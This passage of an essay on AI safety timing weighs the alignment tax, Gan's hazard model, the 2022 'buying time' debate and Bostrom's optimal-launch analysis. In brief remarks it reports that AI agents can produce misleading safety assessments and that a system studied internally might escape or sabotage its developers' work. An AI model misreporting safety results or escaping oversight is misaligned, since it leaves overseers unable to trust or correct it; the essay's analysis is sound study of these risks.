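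*The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further, arguing that it looks increasingly unlikely that safe advanced AI must cost much more than unsafe AI. If aligned systems were more capable than unaligned ones, this kind of deadline would not exist. The essay also cites a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capability and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. This is weak evidence about the tax, because research can serve both goals and still produce an aligned system that costs more.

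Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to level off eventually, which is a more cautious reason for hope. In the model, the value of a then falls to zero, and the deadline disappears if the remaining lag is below the developer's limit. So alignment research would only have to keep up until the tax passed its peak, though Cotton-Barratt notes there could be several peaks. If growth is accelerating, this period might be short in calendar time but still contain a great deal of research.

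There are also reasons to think b is smaller than it looks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents can produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if they aren't trying to sabotage the work. Much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear success criteria and which people systematically misjudge. Errors in these tasks could go unnoticed, and people could combine even correct results into an overconfident conclusion.

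Suppose a = 6 and a developer believes b = 7, but the true value of b is 5 because much of the apparent progress is wrong. The developer therefore thinks aligned systems cost nothing extra. If the errors only hid the lag, the lag would take six years to reach a six-month limit. But the developer may deploy the system immediately, as it would with a low-cost method that hides misalignment. This is a serious problem for any plan that depends on very productive automated research, because false progress and real progress look the same to the developer.

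The two rates aren't independent either. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, John Wentworth objected to treating the range of safe capability and the capability of the best systems as separate quantities, since most measures affect both. He also pointed out that these quantities differ between developers, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had left out such complications to keep the framework simple. They matter for the claim that the deadline can keep receding, because b would have to keep up with a at every developer able to build a dangerous system.

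### Whether growth will keep accelerating

The limit on calendar time exists only if each step of progress is faster than the last, which Christiano told Filan he expected. He said the cost of a given level of AI performance halves in roughly a year. That matters little while AI does a small part of the world's work, but once AI systems can replace human workers, halving their cost is like doubling the workforce. Some of the extra output then goes into improving AI, so the next doubling comes sooner.

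He also described a simpler model without this feedback, in which human output grows by a couple of percent a year and AI output doubles annually. If AI output starts at 1% of human output, it overtakes human output in about seven years and is roughly four times as large two years later. The change is fast, but each doubling afterwards still takes a year. Every further milestone would then gain the same amount of time, and the delay would have no limit. So rapid growth alone does not limit the delay without the feedback.

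Acceleration has some historical precedent. Christiano said that human output once doubled every 10,000 or 100,000 years and now doubles about every 20. Growth has not accelerated in the same way over the last 60 years or so. He suggested that this is because people no longer have more children as they get richer, and because the world already changes about as fast as people can adapt and train. Neither limit applies to AI systems, which developers can copy. He expected bottlenecks, but not enough to prevent very rapid change. He also called himself more of a hobbyist than an expert on these questions.

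The gain in the milestone example depends on how quickly progress accelerates. If each milestone takes 80% as long as the one before, instead of half as long, moving failure from the second milestone to the fifth gains about 6.2 years, and the maximum gain is 12.8 years. If every milestone takes four years, the same move gains 12 years and there is no maximum. The recent drop in the doubling time of METR's time horizon is consistent with acceleration, but a single drop doesn't show that later doublings will be even faster.

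Estimates of how long the fast period will last differ widely. Christiano's best guess was one to five years from when AI doubles human productivity to when human labour is obsolete. He thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would see a good chance that it lasts only a month. In notes on his fictional scenario *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano guessed that getting from a "kind of weird" world to the singularity would take 3 to 30 years, depending partly on regulation and on competition between the United States and China. If a catastrophe would otherwise come one year into that period, better alignment methods could gain at most two years in the shortest case and 29 in the longest.

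### Whether a slowdown removes the limit

In his example with the singularity in 2045, Christiano takes the pace of technology as given. A slowdown changes that pace, while cheaper alignment doesn't. He thought his fictional scenario would be significantly less scary if progress were much slower, mainly because people would have time to solve the problems.

How much a slowdown helps depends on its form. Suppose governments halve the speed of progress after the second milestone. Each later milestone then takes twice as long, so moving failure to the fifth gains three and a half years instead of 21 months. But the intervals still shrink, and the total gain can't exceed four years. If governments instead allow at most one milestone a year, moving failure to the fifth gains only three years, but each further milestone adds another year, so the gain has no maximum.

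However, such a rule becomes stricter over time. It doesn't delay the third milestone, which would have taken a year anyway, but it makes the fourth take twice as long as it otherwise would, the fifth four times as long, and the tenth 128 times as long. The benefits of breaking the rule grow accordingly, and a country that broke it late could make as much progress in a few weeks as the rule permits in years. Carlsmith thinks that early restraint could make later restraint easier, because governments would gain practice and build the necessary infrastructure. He is sceptical of plans to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment, partly because racing creates momentum.

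Carlsmith notes that if developers stop building more capable systems, safety researchers won't have more capable AI to help them. A long slowdown would give institutions the calendar time they need, but less safety research would get done each year than under unrestricted progress.

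## Whether the time obtainable is enough

A delay is long enough if it lets researchers make the next systems acceptably safe. How long that takes depends on how much risk a month of research removes, and nobody has measured this. Experiments can show that a training method makes a model less deceptive, but not how much the method lowers the chance of a catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan therefore asks how productive safety research would have to be for a given delay to be long enough.

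### Danger from running a system and from improving it

State hazard is the danger of operating a system of a given capability, and it accumulates with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Step hazard depends on how far capability rises, not how fast, so a slowdown leaves its total unchanged but adds months of state hazard. A pause prevents further step hazard, but state hazard keeps accumulating while the existing system is in use.

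In Gan's model, safety research reduces both:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × capability gained per month) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Hazard is a rate, so it can be greater than 1. If it adds up to H over some period, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 in a year, or a probability of about 11%.

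At full speed, without regulation, the company uses 45% of its compute for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Moving all compute to safety research gives it 20 times as much but makes it only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns and some learning that needs no dedicated compute.

To estimate how much safety research reduces risk, Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict oversight would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. He treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause with the usual amount of safety research. On that assumption, each month of such research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

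If safety research achieved nothing, some delays would make catastrophe more likely, because they make the company spend more time with dangerous systems. Fixed compute shares of the kind AI Futures Project proposes would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and its older-model rule would raise it by 16.8.

### Seventeen months of work in thirty

In Gan's scenario, the combined hazard from the three leading companies must not exceed 0.049 a month, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The transition takes 18 months at full speed, so the companies have 30 months in all.

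Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17.2 months. That is less than 30 months, but at 57% of the assumed research productivity, the safety work alone would take all 30 months and leave no compute for building the system.

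Gan's solution is to do safety research first and then follow the original development path. Suppose a company starts with 100 units of compute and would normally use 50 for capability research. It instead spends the first year on safety alone. Compute doubles every six months, so after that year the company has 400 units. Capability research then needs only 50 units, now one eighth of the total instead of half, to go as fast as it would have gone at the start. As compute keeps growing, one eighth of it still matches what the company would have used for capability research a year earlier. Every advance therefore arrives a year late, and seven eighths of the compute is free for safety.

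This plan stays within both limits if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. If it is between 57% and 69% as productive, it is unknown whether any plan would work.

Gan's formulas also show how much the available time matters. The table gives their results for delays that Greenblatt and AI Futures Project consider possible, assuming the same monthly limit and growth of compute.

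| Longest acceptable delay | Productivity below which no plan works | Productivity at which Gan's plan works |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 86% | 120% |
| 9 months | 64% | 78% |
| 12 months | 57% | 69% |
| 3 years | 32% | 37% |
| 10 years | 12% | 15% |

A company that can spare only two months would need safety research to be more productive than assumed. An international agreement lasting ten years would be enough even if research were one sixth as productive as assumed, but not if it were one tenth.

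### The remaining risk and the cost to customers

At the assumed productivity, a year of safety research followed by the repeated path leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At 69% of that productivity, the chance is 8%. But the company serves no customers for 30 months, and over five years customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from its services.

If regulators can be confident that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, a cheaper plan is enough. Under this plan, the company does only safety research for seven and a half months, then uses 21% of its compute for capability research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers.

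| Plan | Productivity needed | Risk at assumed productivity | Customer loss over five years | Customer loss over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the monthly limit | 75% | None | None |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute for safety | 69% | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute for safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |
| 12 months of safety research, then 5% of compute for safety | 108% | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |

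Few companies would choose to give up half or all of their service value for two years. Gan also leaves out the effect of lost revenue on compute growth, which the plan depends on. If customers stopped paying, the company might not have four times as much compute a year later.

The inputs are judgements, not measurements. Some come from AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the rest, including how steeply danger rises with capability. The 17.2-month figure follows from these judgements, so it is not independent evidence about how long alignment will take.

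Some forecasters put the risk much lower. Gan cites a group that estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 to 10%. He finds that a lower starting risk doesn't change the productivity needed, but only because he tightens the monthly limit in proportion. With the original limit, a starting risk of 25% would require about 3.6 halvings, or 10.5 months of all-out safety research.

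The optimistic results depend most on the assumption that knowledge gained from early systems fully protects people from later ones. If half of it stops applying as capability rises, even the assumed productivity is too low for the first plan. The monthly limit is also a weak guarantee, because a hazard that stayed at the limit for 30 months would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe. The plans do much better because their hazard is well below the limit most of the time.

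### When a month of delay is worth most

Suppose a company pauses and then resumes the path it was on, at the same speed. The hazard it avoids for each month of a short pause is approximately

value of a month = m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of running the current system. At the start of Gan's 18 months, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002. The value is 0.117, and a one-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. If the company also moves its idle research compute to safety, the chance falls to about 68%.

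Pausing for a month is worth less the later it happens, because the system at that point is more dangerous and less of the hazard is still ahead. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause after month 15.9 adds risk. At full speed, three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months, so a company that waits for obvious danger may have almost no time to respond.

However, stronger systems may make safety research more productive, and lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the company moves its research compute to safety.

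| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if it starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting noticeably lowers the risk only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses value, and even then by just three percentage points.

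A common objection to early pauses is that they add little alignment progress. At that stage, few people work on the problem, they don't know how the dangerous system will be built, and they have only weaker models to study. A one-year halt to AI development in 2000 would have delayed every later advance by a year, but hardly anyone would have spent that year on alignment.

Gan's result is compatible with this objection because the two concern different dates. His month zero is the arrival of the Automated Coder. A pause then would come early in the transition, but researchers would already have very capable systems to study.

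Earlier delays may also help later because, as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out, a longer wait for general AI lets people build up more resources before the critical period. For example, if the number of alignment researchers grows by 20% a year, delaying the critical period by a year means that 20% more of them are available when it begins, even if the extra year itself produces little research.

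The case for waiting also assumes that someone can start the pause at the right moment. In Gan's scenario, companies going at full speed exceed the monthly limit from month 13.1. A pause after that can still lower the total risk, but the limit will already have been exceeded. Under the conditions in the last row of the table, no starting date keeps a 12-month pause within the limit. If regulators allow a hazard about three times as high, a pause stays within the limit only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Starting it in that window would be difficult even with good information about how dangerous each system is.

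### The 2022 debate on buying time

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in 2022 that the share of alignment researchers working on delaying AI, instead of on alignment itself, should rise from about 20% to between 40% and 60%. They reasoned that delaying AI by a year would give every alignment researcher another year, including the best ones, who they thought might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median researcher. Someone of average ability might therefore achieve more by working to delay AI than by doing alignment research.

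The three authors most valued "end time", the period just before a company would deploy a dangerous system. By then, more researchers would be working on alignment, and they would know what kind of system they had to align. AI assistants might also make a year of research five to ten times as valuable as a year in 2022. One way to gain such time was to develop tests that reveal dangerous behaviour and use the results to persuade companies to stop. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, which shows that this can happen, although the decision delayed a release and not necessarily the system's internal use.

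The post appeared on another forum as *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022), where a commenter called Linch objected that perhaps 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable. Buying time would then be about 100 times less efficient on average than alignment research, so a person would need to be 100 times better at it than at alignment research.

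If 300 people do equal amounts of alignment research, each contributes 1/300 of a year's progress annually, so someone who spends a year buying time instead breaks even by delaying AI by 1/300 of a year, or about 29 hours. If there are 30,000 equally productive capability researchers, this is equivalent to getting 100 of them to stop work for a year. Few people could persuade 100 researchers individually, but someone who helps design a widely used safety test or a law might delay the whole field by more than 29 hours. Linch's objection is therefore strong against personal persuasion and weaker against measures that affect every developer. The headcounts are rough guesses from 2022.

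The follow-up *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022) listed possible measures. In a comment on it, Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at DeepMind, doubted that many people could do this work well. He thought about half of the measures, such as wide outreach to AI researchers, would do more harm than good if done badly, and that this was probably already happening. He considered the other half excellent, including safety standards and coordination between companies, but thought people should work on them by joining the companies' own safety and governance teams.

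Shah had asked at least 19 people to make a case for working on alignment, and only two gave an argument he didn't consider clearly flawed. He feared that a large campaign would spread false beliefs about why AI is dangerous, and that the most popular demonstrations would not be the most accurate. For instance, people who believe AI is merely unreliable might keep it away from nuclear weapons but see no danger in a general-purpose model.

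One reader replied that researchers can do useful work without being able to defend the whole case, and that many could learn to defend it within a few months. Another thought a general sense that AI is risky was more valuable than Shah allowed, but agreed that the average outreach attempt was probably slightly harmful. Shah's test measured whether people could convince him, not whether they could persuade a company to wait. His criticism is still a good reason not to move half the field into persuasion, but it does little to weaken the case for delay itself.

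Larsen and colleagues also discussed the danger that slowing careful companies would let careless ones catch up, which Larsen considered the strongest argument against buying time. They guessed that the leading companies were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious rivals. They accepted the risk because they thought most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment at all. If a solution exists and the main problem is getting developers to use it, the danger from careless rivals matters more.

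### One percentage point a year

Further delay stops being worthwhile when its other harms exceed the AI risk it removes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares AI with other threats to humanity's survival. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. At that rate, alignment would take about 50 years to solve.

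Natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, according to the estimates McAleese used from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. If these were the only other dangers, even a 1,000-year delay would add little risk. But engineered pandemics and other new technologies add about 8% over a century, and an aligned superintelligence might help prevent such catastrophes. McAleese concluded that further delay would eventually stop being worthwhile, as alignment research reached diminishing returns, but he didn't say when.

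Spread evenly, 8% over a century is about 0.08 percentage points a year. One percentage point of progress on alignment is about twelve times as much, so on these figures delay is worthwhile until alignment research has slowed to about a twelfth of its original rate. But new technologies may not arrive evenly, and a single dangerous invention could quickly change the comparison.

The weakest number is the estimate that alignment research removes one percentage point of risk a year. McAleese called it very uncertain but considered an error of up to a factor of ten acceptable, because other risks differ from it by much more than that. This is true of asteroids and nuclear war, but not of engineered pandemics. If alignment research removed only 0.1 percentage points a year, the reduction would barely outweigh the risk from other new technologies. The 50-year figure doesn't support the estimate,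 because it is the same guess in another form.

McAleese's guess is also far lower than the productivity of safety research in Gan's scenario. A fall from 50% to 49% removes a fiftieth of the risk in a year, while a year of ordinary safety research in Gan's model removes almost two thirds of the later hazard. Part of the difference may be real, because McAleese was thinking of the research of 2022 and Gan of research on far more capable systems. But it also shows how little anyone knows about how much a year of safety research reduces the risk, which matters most in judging whether the time obtainable is enough.

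### Lives lost while waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts a different harm, the deaths that occur while superintelligence is delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

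Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. An immediate launch then raises their life expectancy if the probability x that it kills everyone is below about 97%, the point at which (1 − x) × 1,400 equals 40. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the threshold falls to about 33%.

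This compares launching now with never launching. If people can wait while safety improves, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic model is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r = 0.105. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

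| Annual fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety progress is very fast, and not worth the deaths that occur in the meantime if it is very slow. The longest waits are justified when the initial risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

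The death rate in this model is too high for short delays. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure is less than 0.8% (62 million deaths among about 8.2 billion people). The average person has 40 years left, but most deaths come towards the end of that period. With the actual rate, the best wait for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to roughly a decade. The conclusion that only modest delays are worthwhile at such a risk depends heavily on the simplified death rate.

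Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, and then to bring diminishing returns. In one example, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year and much more slowly after that. The best pause then lasts about 1.3 years, whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely.

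This seems to conflict with Gan's finding that late pauses can raise the risk, because Bostrom's main calculation treats launch as the dangerous event, while in Gan's model the system is already dangerous when the company runs it internally. At the end of Gan's full-speed path, state hazard alone is about 0.6 a month, which means a 45% chance of catastrophe in a single month. Bostrom does consider that the world may become more dangerous before launch, and finds that if the death rate doubles, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% shrinks from 1.3 years to about seven months. His advice works only if developers can study the system without letting it escape or sabotage their work, and METR's warnings about internal use make this doubtful.

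Letting safety tests determine the length of a pause may also be better than fixing it in advance. In a version of Bostrom's model with safety tests, developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. In one scenario, this raises the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. The tests help only if developers act on the results.

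Bostrom warns that poorly timed or designed pauses could do more harm than good. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, and a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban. These dangers are hard to express in months, and his calculations of the best waiting time don't include them.

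Someone who values future generations could also reject the starting point of counting only people alive today. A catastrophe would then destroy far more than the lives of people alive today, while a delay of a few years would hardly change the total value of the future. Bostrom notes that very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they lower existential risk, but he leaves that analysis for later work. The main limit on useful delay would then be the other existential risks McAleese considered, rather than deaths during the delay.
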